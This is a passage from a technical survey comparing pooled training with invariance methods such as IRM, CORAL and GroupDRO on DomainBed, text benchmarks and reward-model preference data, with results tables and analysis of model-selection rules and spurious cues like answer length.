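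The pooled baseline also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them: 98.0% against 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because the older results often came from smaller networks. But they show that a better network or more careful tuning can easily outweigh the gain a paper attributes to its algorithm.

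Pooled training later lost its lead on PACS. In the version published in 2021, which covers fourteen methods and 58,000 models, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 85.5% for pooled training on PACS and 87.8% for a newer competitor, Representation Self-Challenging. Across the four datasets, pooled training still averaged slightly higher than the best published results, at 81.9% against 81.6%. When they ran the fourteen methods themselves, including Representation Self-Challenging, again none beat pooled training by more than a point on average, and no improvement was statistically significant. They advised practitioners to use either pooled training or CORAL, which had the highest average.

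They also give a reason why so many methods perform about equally. Most have settings at which they behave like pooled training, such as a penalty strength of zero. If a selection rule favours those settings, the comparison is effectively between two runs of pooled training.

### The exception: Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the only dataset in the DomainBed suite designed so that the correlation between a spurious cue, colour, and the label reverses in one domain. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three domains. Arjovsky and colleagues tested only on the domain where the colour correlation reverses, while DomainBed tested on each domain in turn.

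| Selection rule | Method | Test: colour agrees 90% | Test: colour agrees 80% | Test: colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Pooled | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Pooled | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Oracle selection | Pooled | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

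The last column is the case IRM was designed for, and with oracle selection IRM leads by 35 points. GroupDRO reaches 37.4% there and CORAL 29.4%. But under either selection rule that a developer could use in practice, IRM does no better than pooled training, and both get the wrong answer because they follow colour almost perfectly.

When the reversed domain is held out for testing, colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled training images. On validation images from the training domains, a model that follows colour therefore scores about 85%, while one that follows shape scores at most about 75%. IRM evidently produced some shape-following models among its twenty, since oracle selection found them, but training-domain validation rejects them because they are less accurate on those images. Leave-one-domain-out validation also favours models that follow colour, because colour learned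 in the 90% domain also works in the 80% domain, and vice versa. Picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst training domain would not help either, because a model that follows colour still scores 80% there.

In the first two columns, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label for only 45% or 50% of the pool and is nearly useless for prediction. Pooled training then learns shape without an invariance penalty and comes within about two points of the 75% ceiling. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a training domain with colour reversed brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to the median, whereas adding another domain with colour in the usual direction did not. For preference data, this suggests that including a source in which shorter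 answers tend to win could provide much of the benefit of an invariance penalty.

Leave-one-domain-out validation failed badly in those same two columns. A model trained on only one of the two remaining domains learns that domain's colour rule, which is wrong in the other. A model that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%, so this validation method probably favoured settings under which training barely worked. Pooled training's seven-dataset average is 3.2 points lower with this method than with training-domain validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points.

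IRM's small lead in the oracle column of the earlier table also comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points below pooled training.

### Does the finding still hold?

*Understanding Domain Generalization* noted in 2024 that there was still no clear evidence that specialised methods beat pooled training across the standard benchmarks. The most recent large test, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026), compared pooled training with eight specialised methods on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. It used six datasets covering action recognition, fault diagnosis in motors, and sentiment analysis from video, audio and text. The study tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, chose the best settings by training-domain validation, and retrained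 with them on two more random seeds. In total, it trained 7,402 networks.

| Task | Pooled training | Adversarial alignment | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Motor faults at four speeds | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment across datasets and languages | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% |

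The action-recognition results are for video with sound. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is fair for sentiment and for the human, animal and cartoon data, where the two-point lead is about as large as the variation between seeds, but it understates the gains of five points on the kitchen data and eight on the motor data.

Those two gains are hard to use, though, because a developer has to choose a method before seeing the test scores, and the method that did best on kitchens came last on motors, below pooled training. The kitchen gain also depended on the network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers, the best of the four specialised methods they retested beat pooled training by only 0.7 points on kitchens, and two of the four did worse than pooled training on the human, animal and cartoon data.

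The gains are also weak evidence about invariance, because the study does not include IRM, GroupDRO or CORAL, and the best performers rely on other techniques, such as extra self-supervised tasks or learning from a slowly averaged copy of the model. The method most similar to those considered here is in the middle column, and uses gradient reversal to remove domain information from the features. It beat pooled training in all four rows, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. With transformers, the advantage on the kitchen dataset vanished (56.1% against 56.0%), but it was still 1.5 points on the other action dataset.

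Dong and colleagues concede that ten trials may not find each method's best settings, but argue that this cannot explain the small gains because it affects all methods equally. The effect is not quite equal, because ten trials cover the search space less well when a method has more hyperparameters. Equal budgets may therefore somewhat understate what the specialised methods could do.

Their clearest practical result was that training on several domains rather than one raised pooled accuracy by 8.5 points on kitchens, 7.4 on the human, animal and cartoon data and 27.3 on motors, more in every case than switching to the best specialised method. More domains also meant more training examples, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. Pretraining can matter even more. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, reached 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon data without any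 training on the task, but the best such general model reached only 39.7% on kitchens. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the possibility that recent progress on image benchmarks also comes from stronger pretrained models rather than better fine-tuning methods.

### Can these benchmarks detect a benefit?

The main objection to DomainBed is that most of its datasets don't test the problem invariance methods are meant to solve, which is that some cues work in training but fail in the test domain. Without such cues, an invariance method can at best match pooled training.

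Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves wrote that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberately planted spurious cues, also sets Colored MNIST apart from the rest of the suite. *OoD Bench* (2022) sorted benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominated them and found that the methods that did well on one kind showed limitations on the other.

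Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) devised a test of this complaint in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on fresh examples from the training domains also tend to be more accurate on the new domain, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues considered this a defect of the benchmarks, whereas some researchers had taken it as a sign that spurious cues rarely do harm in practice. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious cues, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains one such condition, that the non-causal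 cue must reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently less informative.

The two-cue example from the theory above shows how this works. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the better-quality answer wins, the same in every source, and $t$ the share in which the longer answer wins. A reward model follows length in a share $q$ of the pairs where the two cues conflict, and quality in the rest. Its accuracy is

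$$p + q\,(t-p).$$

Among models that differ only in $q$, a one-point rise in accuracy on the training sources therefore goes with a change on the new source of

$$\frac{t_{\text{new}}-p}{t_{\text{train}}-p}$$

points. With $p=0.75$ and $t_{\text{train}}=0.85$, a new source where the longer answer wins 80% of the time gives a slope of $+0.5$. The more a model leans on length, the better it does everywhere, and pooled training is the right choice. Where the longer answer wins only 55% of the time the slope is $-2$, and invariance pays. For a cue that helps in training, the slope turns negative exactly when $t_{\text{new}}$ falls below $p$, which is also the point at which the invariant rule overtakes the pooled one.

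Real models differ in how well they judge quality as well as in how much they use any one cue. Better judgment raises accuracy on both old and new sources. If this variation dominates, the points can form a rising line even though relying on length lowers accuracy on the new source. A rising line is therefore good evidence that better models generally do better on the new source, but weaker evidence that no cue fails there.

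Averaging over test examples can also hide a failing cue. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher training-domain accuracy predicts lower accuracy. They found coherent groups like this, sometimes covering more than half of the test set. Because they searched for this pattern, some of what they found could be chance. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would still do well with pooled training, but a method that helped on those examples and hurt on the others could look useless on the whole test set. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that the negative pattern occurs in real-world data as well as artificial data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*.

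So the reply succeeds against the broad reading of DomainBed, that pooled training is as good as invariance under any shift, because six of the seven datasets could hardly have shown an advantage for invariance. It does not rescue the methods, because Colored MNIST does meet the condition, and IRM failed there under both usable selection rules. The two problems are connected, because on a benchmark where invariance can help, the models that score highest on the training domains do worst on the new one, so training-domain validation will tend to pick the wrong model. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), which describes the work on misspecified benchmarks, accordingly includes alternative selection criteria in its recommendations. An invariance method needs a selection rule that can pick the right model without labels from the new domain, and DomainBed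 did not find one.

### Which preference datasets could show a difference?

A fair test must hold out a whole preference dataset, but by the formula above, that may not be enough. Suppose that an experimenter trains on Stack and RLCD and holds out WebGPT, and that the stable cues are right 75% of the time ($p = 0.75$). By Singhal and colleagues' counts, $t_{\text{train}}$ is about 0.61 and $t_{\text{new}}$ about 0.56. Both are below $p$, so a model that relies less on length does better on the training sources and on WebGPT, and the slope is $+1.4$. Pooled training would already teach the model to rely less on length, so the test could not show a benefit from removing the length cue.

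The slope becomes negative if preferences are so noisy that the stable cues are right only 60% of the time. That is plausible for WebGPT, where Singhal and colleagues' reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy. Even then, a model that followed length whenever the cues conflicted would score only about four points lower on WebGPT than one that never did. Detecting a smaller difference would take thousands of test pairs and several training runs.

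Length is only one cue, and others may vary more between sources. The image results cannot settle whether they do, but there is some evidence that spurious correlations affect text too. Stanford HAI reports that the same team found them to be a concern when it applied its framework to Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites. That dataset involves judging single comments rather than pairs of answers.

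An experimenter can check a set of preference datasets in the same way before comparing methods on it, by training a range of reward models, including some that deliberately over-use length or formatting, and plotting their accuracy on the training sources against their accuracy on the held-out source. If the two accuracies rise together even among models that differ mainly in how much they use a cue, a tie between invariance training and pooling on that source gives little evidence about how either would perform if the cue stopped predicting preferences. Because the check uses labels from the held-out source, it can be used to assess the benchmark but not to choose the final model.

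Results should also be reported separately for each source, because averages across datasets can hide variation that matters, according to Stanford HAI's account. In DomainBed with oracle selection, for example, IRM's 35-point win on the reversed digits shrinks to 0.3 points in the seven-dataset average. A reward model could likewise gain a lot on one unusual source and lose a little on several ordinary ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on which kind of source the model will be used on.

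## Does pooled training hold up on text and language models?

Reward models are fine-tuned language models, so experiments on text are more relevant to them than experiments on photographs. The text results depend heavily on the source of the shift between training and test data. On real collections of text, pooled training has matched the invariance methods or come close. But when an experimenter plants a cue, varies its strength between training environments and reverses it in the test, IRM can beat pooled training by more than 50 points.

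### When the environment predicts the label

As a language model reads a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations, while the language model itself stays fixed. Karlekar and colleagues fitted probes for three properties, and grouped the training texts into environments for each:

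| Property | Environments |
|---|---|
| Singular or plural subject | Simple sentences; sentences with a relative clause |
| Harmful or harmless request | Direct requests; requests disguised by role-play and similar devices |
| Toxic or benign statement | The eight groups of people the statements are about |

Karlekar and colleagues used four models, from the 2019 model GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Pooled training here means fitting one direction in activation space by logistic regression on all the examples together. IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO also fit one direction, but they use the environment labels. The paper's own method, CARE, learns a shared direction plus a perpendicular correction for each environment.

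For the first two properties, the researchers made the environment correlate with the label. In training, 95% of harmful requests were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were direct. In the tests, they kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven combinations of property, model and layer.

| Test data | Pooled | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CARE, shared direction |
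|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link as in training | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| Link reversed | 26.3% | 25.8% | 28.8% | 24.5% | 70.4% |

With the link removed, the pooled probe and all three invariance methods did no better than guessing on subject number in two of the models, scoring 50–52%. The largest gain over pooled training came from V-REx, which scored 41.5% against 31.3% on one layer of GPT-2 with the link reversed.

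These failures are unsurprising given the design. If the labels are balanced, a probe that detects only whether a request is disguised is right 95% of the time in both environments, with the same average loss in each. The V-REx variance is therefore zero, and the worst environment is no worse than the average. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the same scaling of the scores is best in both environments. All three methods therefore treat the spurious cue as stable. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of label and environment would have removed the spurious link from the training data, but none of the baselines does this.

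CARE's large lead is also weak evidence for using environment labels. In a robustness check on subject number, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped some of those labels before training. Flipping 50% of them leaves no information in the labels. With Ministral-3B, the shared direction then scored 75.0% on the reversed test, compared with 77.6% with correct labels. With GPT-2, it scored 88.0% with the flipped labels and 83.5% with the correct ones. So on this task, most of the gain must come from something else in CARE's training. One candidate is its requirement that each direction have length one, but the paper does not test this separately in a pooled probe.

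### New groups and a new dataset

Two other tests are more like holding out a preference dataset. In the toxicity test, statements about LGBTQ people made up 65% of the training data, and statements about seven other groups made up 5% each. Each test mixture instead gave the 65% share to a different one of those seven groups. In the harmful-request test, the researchers applied their trained probes to 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset they had not used in training or validation.

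| Test | Model | Pooled | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, new mixtures | GPT-2, layer 9 | 61.0% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 61.7% |
| | GPT-2, layer 11 | 61.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| | Ministral-3B | 72.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Harmful requests, new dataset | Gemma-2B | 65.7% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 79.7% |
| | Qwen2.5, layer 10 | 61.7% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
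| | Qwen2.5, layer 15 | 63.3% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 67.9% |

On WildGuard, the new dataset, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO all stayed within 1.3 points of pooled training. This is effectively a tie, since the sampling error on a single accuracy is about 2.4 points with 400 prompts. The comparison is reasonably fair because the grids allowed 18 combinations of settings for pooled training and 24 to 36 for the three invariance methods, and the researchers chose among them without using test data. (CARE's grid had more than 300.) But the probes were trained on the data with the 95% link, which the invariance methods could not detect. For Gemma, removing the link had already cut pooled accuracy from 94.5% to 70.8% on the original dataset, and moving to WildGuard cut it by only another five points.

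On toxicity, the invariance methods did worse than pooled training on GPT-2 and better on Ministral. Both gaps also appear on the training mixture, where IRM scored 57.0% and pooled training 65.6% on layer 9 of GPT-2, while V-REx scored 80.5% and pooled training 78.4% on Ministral. So the gaps probably reflect how well each method fitted the data rather than how well it handled the shift. After the validation split, each of the smaller groups had only about 14 training examples, too few to show much about which cues are stable.

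Karlekar and colleagues also tested toxicity on five groups absent from training. CARE's shared direction had the highest average accuracy with each of the three probes, and came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of probe and group.

### Real differences between contexts

A direction may fail in a new context because it relied on a spurious cue or because the model represents the property differently there. Every invariance method treats both kinds of variation as noise, so in the second case, using a single direction discards information that would have helped. CARE's corrections for each environment address this problem.

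Karlekar and colleagues illustrated this by adding artificial signals to real GPT-2 activations. When both environments shared the signal, pooled training reached 99.7% on a reversed test, leaving almost no errors for invariance training to correct. They then added a component specific to each environment that partly opposed the shared one. Pooled training, V-REx and GroupDRO each scored 95.8%, while IRM scored 74.3%. When the two environments had conflicting signals and no useful signal in common, pooled training fell to 54.1% and IRM to 36.3%, while the version of CARE that used V-REx and was given each example's environment reached 96.4%. This last case is the same problem as the labelling shift that Zhu and colleagues studied, where a predictor needs information about which annotators it is predicting.

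On the real tasks, however, using information about the environment could reduce accuracy. When the link was reversed, adding the correction reduced CARE's accuracy on subject number from 79.4% to 6.1% with Ministral, because the correction had learned the link. On WildGuard, it reduced Gemma's accuracy from 79.7% to 64.7%. A reward model with a separate component for each source could have a similar problem, because each component would learn its source's spurious cues along with the annotators' real preferences.

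### Planted cues that vary in strength

IRM needs a cue whose relationship with the label differs between environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, set up this situation in three text-classification tasks: whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. The datasets have between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. A small language model, DistilBERT, converted each text into 768 numbers and stayed frozen, so pooled training and IRM differed only in how they fitted a linear classifier to those numbers.

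The researchers created spurious cues in three ways:

- **The label causes the cue.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text, depending on the label. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **A hidden factor causes both.** A random variable influenced the label and also, with an error rate of 1% or 10%, which word they inserted.
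- **Selection creates the link.** They inserted nothing, but chose examples so that an existing feature matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. For film genres, the feature was length: most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers short ones.

In the test data, each cue pointed the wrong way every time. The table shows accuracy with pooled training, then with IRM.

| Source of the cue | Helpful reviews | News topics | Film genres |
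|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM beat pooled training in all nine cases on the reversed data, but lost in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, on data resembling the training environments. A developer who picks the most accurate model on data like the training environments would therefore pick pooled training, which is the same selection problem as in Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength by accuracy on the reversed data, which is oracle selection. They also gave both methods the same learning rate instead of tuning pooled training separately.

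### Noise and penalty strength

The size of IRM's advantage depends on label noise. In the following results for news topics, the label causes the cue, and the researchers replaced a given share of the training labels with wrong ones.

| Label noise | Pooled | IRM, $\lambda=50$ | IRM, $\lambda=75$ | IRM, $\lambda=100$ | IRM, $\lambda=125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.9% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
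| 10% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 75.9% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 76.6% | 78.4% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

With clean labels, the text predicts the topic so well that pooled training makes little use of the planted word, and a strong IRM penalty only lowers accuracy. At 25% noise, a model that predicted the topic perfectly from the text would match only 75% of the training labels. The planted word matches 80% on average, so pooled training relies on the word, as it relied on length in the two-cue example. IRM's accuracy varies by less than four points across the noise levels with the two weaker penalties, and is lowest on clean labels with the two stronger ones.

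In the noisy rows, all four strengths beat pooled training by a wide margin, so oracle selection among them does not explain the gain. But the tested range was narrow, and the useful strength varied greatly between tasks. The same paper uses $\lambda=1000$ for an experiment on biographies, while $\lambda=10$ was the most accurate setting in one on film reviews.

The results for a hidden common cause are less secure. In the penalty sweep, pooled training beats IRM at every noise level on all three tasks. On news topics with 20% noise, for example, pooled training scores 81.4% and IRM at most 78.3%. But in the main results for the same kind of cue, IRM is ahead by 45 points. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently outperforms pooled training and do not explain the conflict, so IRM's three wins in the main results need replication.

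They also identify conditions under which IRM should fail. If the two environments are statistically identical, the data give no evidence that the cue is unstable, so IRM behaves like pooled training. If a hidden factor affects the label more strongly in one environment than in the other, there may be no stable rule to find. If the label produces the text, as a film's genre shapes its description, IRM works only if each label's share stays constant across environments. Otherwise the best prediction for the same text changes between environments even though the way labels produce text does not. They kept the classes balanced, so their success on film genres does not test this last case.

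### From planted words to real associations

Two further experiments used less artificial cues. The first used biographies labelled with a profession, where gender is associated with some jobs. For each pair of professions, the researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs, pooled training scored 43.4% and IRM 78.8%. IRM's advantage was larger for similar professions (28.3% against 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% against 85.3%), presumably because vocabulary alone separates a rapper from a nurse more easily than a physician from a nurse.

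The association with gender is real, but its strength and reversal are artificial. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels because professional vocabulary would otherwise have predicted the labels too well for gender to matter much.

The second experiment better shows what happens when a cue is rare and partly meaningful. The researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, using Morgan Freeman's mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. A language model may already associate these names with different kinds of films. The test combined unmodified reviews with reviews containing a matching or misleading name. Pooled training scored 73.9%, IRM with a weak penalty 74.5% and IRM with a strong penalty 70.4%. The weak penalty's 0.6-point gain over pooled training is about the size of the variation between random seeds.

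The strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1%, but reduced it on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. It also overcorrected, so that accuracy on positive reviews was about five points higher when they contained Sandler's name, the supposedly negative cue. Averaging over positive and negative reviews partly hid this, because the misleading name still hurt accuracy on the negative ones. The equivalent mistake for length in a reward model would be rewarding short answers for being short.

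### Earlier benchmarks with real sources

Most earlier evidence comes from text the experimenters did not alter. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, includes three relevant tasks. Unlike the probe studies, it fine-tuned its language models. It chose penalty strengths on validation data that differed from the training data in a different way than the test data did. This avoids oracle selection while still rewarding models that generalise.

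| Task | Pooled | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings by new reviewers, accuracy at the tenth percentile | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Code completion in new repositories | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

Pooled training came first on both tasks with unseen sources. These tasks have many more environments than a typical image benchmark, so a shortage of environments is a less likely explanation for the invariance methods' failure than it was in DomainBed. In the toxic comments task, the same groups appear in training and testing. Its results support reweighting more than invariance, because GroupDRO gained by giving more weight to a rare group, and *WILDS* attributes the gains of CORAL and IRM to extra sampling of that group in its implementation.

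Real shifts in text may also be too mild for an invariance method to help much. *WILDS* tested other divisions of Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as by product category or date, and many reduced pooled accuracy only modestly. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that supports this, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM had limited benefits when the environments were genres of text, and did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias.

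Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, chose harder shifts. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three unseen ones. Plain fine-tuning remained a strong baseline against five methods for improving robustness. The best of them, which trains on slightly perturbed inputs, improved the score on nine of the fifteen unseen datasets and raised the average by only 0.9 points. None of the five is an invariance method, and with a single training dataset per task there were no environments to compare, so BOSS provides little evidence about IRM or related methods. *SAFT* (2024) reports that updating only a small part of the network consistently improves on plain fine-tuning on the unseen datasets.

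BOSS provides better evidence on whether spurious cues do harm in text. For most pairs of datasets, models that scored higher on the training dataset also scored higher on the unseen one. The clearest exception was a set of toxic comments altered by an automated attack, on which models that scored higher in training scored lower. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models relied on spurious cues that the attack removed. Here too, the researchers constructed the case in which an invariance method might have helped.

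### From single texts to preference pairs

The mathematics of the frozen-model experiments carries over closely. If a reward model keeps its features $\phi$ fixed and learns only a linear score $r=w^\top\phi$, the score gap is

$$\Delta = w^\top\big(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is then logistic regression without an intercept on the difference between two answers' features. An experimenter could repeat the planted-cue tests on preference pairs with few other changes, for example by making the preferred answer contain a certain phrase 70% of the time in one source and 90% in another.

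Preference pairs avoid some of these problems. Both answers in a pair come from the same source, so the source alone cannot predict which one is preferred, and there is no direct equivalent of the link between source and label that made the probes for harmful requests fail. Changes in the share of each label are not a concern either, since swapping the two answers swaps the label. Hidden factors whose influence varies are still a problem. For example, annotators' expertise may affect their choices more in one dataset than in another.

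The planted cues were also much stronger than length was in the datasets Singhal and colleagues measured. They reversed completely in the test, which length did not do in any of those datasets. But preference labels may be about as noisy as the labels in the noisiest rows above, where IRM's advantage was largest.

Full fine-tuning is the largest remaining difference. A linear classifier on frozen features can only reweight what the language model already represents, whereas training a reward model usually changes the representation too. The reward model therefore has more ways to satisfy an invariance penalty on the training data while using unstable cues, as in the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results. Among these experiments, only *WILDS* applied the invariance methods to fine-tuned language models, and the methods did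 not beat pooled training on its unseen reviewers and repositories.

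## What gains have been reported for invariant reward models, and against which baselines?

Several research groups have trained reward models to ignore some kind of variation in the data, and all report better accuracy than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Average gains on unfamiliar preference pairs are mostly between two and five points. But none of these groups used whole preference datasets as environments, and some of the gains shrink a lot against a stronger baseline.

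### Adapting to a target domain without labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, address the case where a developer has labelled pairs from one domain but only unlabelled prompts and answers from the domain that matters. Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to Gemma-2b, a language model with two billion parameters. One output is the reward score, which learns from the labelled pairs. The other is a critic, which learns to give higher values to texts from the labelled domain than to texts from the target. The largest gap in average value that a suitably smooth critic can reach is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two domains' features lie. Meanwhile, the language model adjusts its features to shrink that gap:

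$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\max_{\psi}\; R_{S}(r_{\theta,\phi})+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{S}[d_{\theta,\psi}]-\mathbb{E}_{T}[d_{\theta,\psi}]\big).$$

Here $S$ is the labelled domain, $T$ the target domain, $r$ the reward score and $d$ the critic's value. A further term keeps the critic smooth. The method is domain-adversarial training with a different measure of distance, and it is a form of domain adaptation because it uses text from the target domain.

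Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with plain training on the labelled domain and with two other baselines. The first adds the text-generation loss from GRM, a method Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* to keep reward training from distorting a language model's features. The second adds training on next-word prediction on the target domain's texts. The last column shows the results of a model trained on the target domain's own labels.

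| Labelled domain → target | Plain | GRM loss | Next-word prediction | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai, Chinese | 62.1% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites → original posts | 67.1% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Essay fragments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

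The first three rows give preference accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and human marks. DIAL beats next-word prediction by 4 to 19 points in the first three rows. Both methods use the same target text, so access to that text alone cannot explain DIAL's advantage.

None of those rows resembles a move to a new preference dataset, though. The first two use Reddit questions and answers. In the first, the researchers machine-translated the English data, so every target text has a counterpart in the labelled domain, which may be why DIAL does as well as training on the target's own labels. In the second, a language model rewrote the training posts in formal English. The preferences come from the same Reddit communities before and after the change, so neither row contains a labelling shift. In the third row, both domains come from one safety dataset, so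 there is no shift to be invariant to, and DIAL's gain comes from adding 130,000 unlabelled examples to ten labelled ones.

The essay row has the largest change of content, from fragments of 10 to 100 words to essays of 200 to 600. DIAL improves on plain training by 0.048 in this row, but the GRM loss does slightly better without using any target data. DIAL scores higher than GRM on the paper's other correlation measure, 0.577 against 0.567. Both differences between DIAL and GRM are within the variation between seeds. All the methods remain far below the 0.855 reached with target labels.

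A toy experiment tests reliance on spurious cues more directly. The model must pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which belong to the same category. If those four are always desserts in training, the model can succeed by choosing whatever is not a dessert, but that rule doesn't help when the four are fruits. Over 20 pairs of categories, average accuracy on the target category was 31.8% with plain training and 55.9% with DIAL (guessing gives 20%). DIAL was ahead in every pair.

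Wu and Choudhury also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong answer winning, and $K$ a limit on how steeply its scores can change. Their theorem states

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' distributions of single answers. The proof assumes that these distributions also determine how the answers are paired, which real datasets need not satisfy. Take four answers, A to D, from best to worst, and a reward model that ranks them C, D, A, B. If the labelled domain pairs A with B and C with D, the model gets every pair right. If the target pairs A with C and B with D, it gets every pair wrong, although the same four answers appear equally often in both domains and $W_1$ is zero. Preference datasets do pair answers differently, as RLCD's contrasting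 prompts and Stack's user posts show.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that alignment can also match the wrong things. If the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in one domain and a fruit among vegetables in the other, the model could match fruits with vegetables and keep a spurious rule. They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

DIAL's results therefore lack the first control, a wholly unseen source. It is also unclear whether the tuning was equal. The researchers chose a lower learning rate for DIAL in the ten-example test and a higher weight decay on the noisy posts, although they checked that the higher weight decay did not help plain training. Mixture weights are barely relevant with a single labelled source, but the balance between labelled and unlabelled data matters. For a fixed amount of data on Korean legal questions, the best mix was about 60% labelled English and 40% unlabelled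 Korean.

### When the dataset determines the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used labels that are closer to dataset labels. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, people mostly asked for assistance and judged how helpful the answers were. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. The type of prompt therefore indicates which objective the annotator had. A reward model may learn to tie the objective to the prompt type, and then fail when it is used to score the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts.

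An earlier project had added synthetic labels to HH-RLHF, so that every pair had a preference under both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the share of training examples whose objective matched the prompt type. They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples, using fixed features from Llama-3-8B, and gave all three the objective for each example. The base model is a single network that takes the objective as an extra input. The multi-head model learns shared features and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a classifier that predicts the objective from the shared features, and uses gradient reversal to train those features to make the prediction fail.

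The table shows accuracy on new pairs whose objective did not match the prompt type.

| Training examples that match | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
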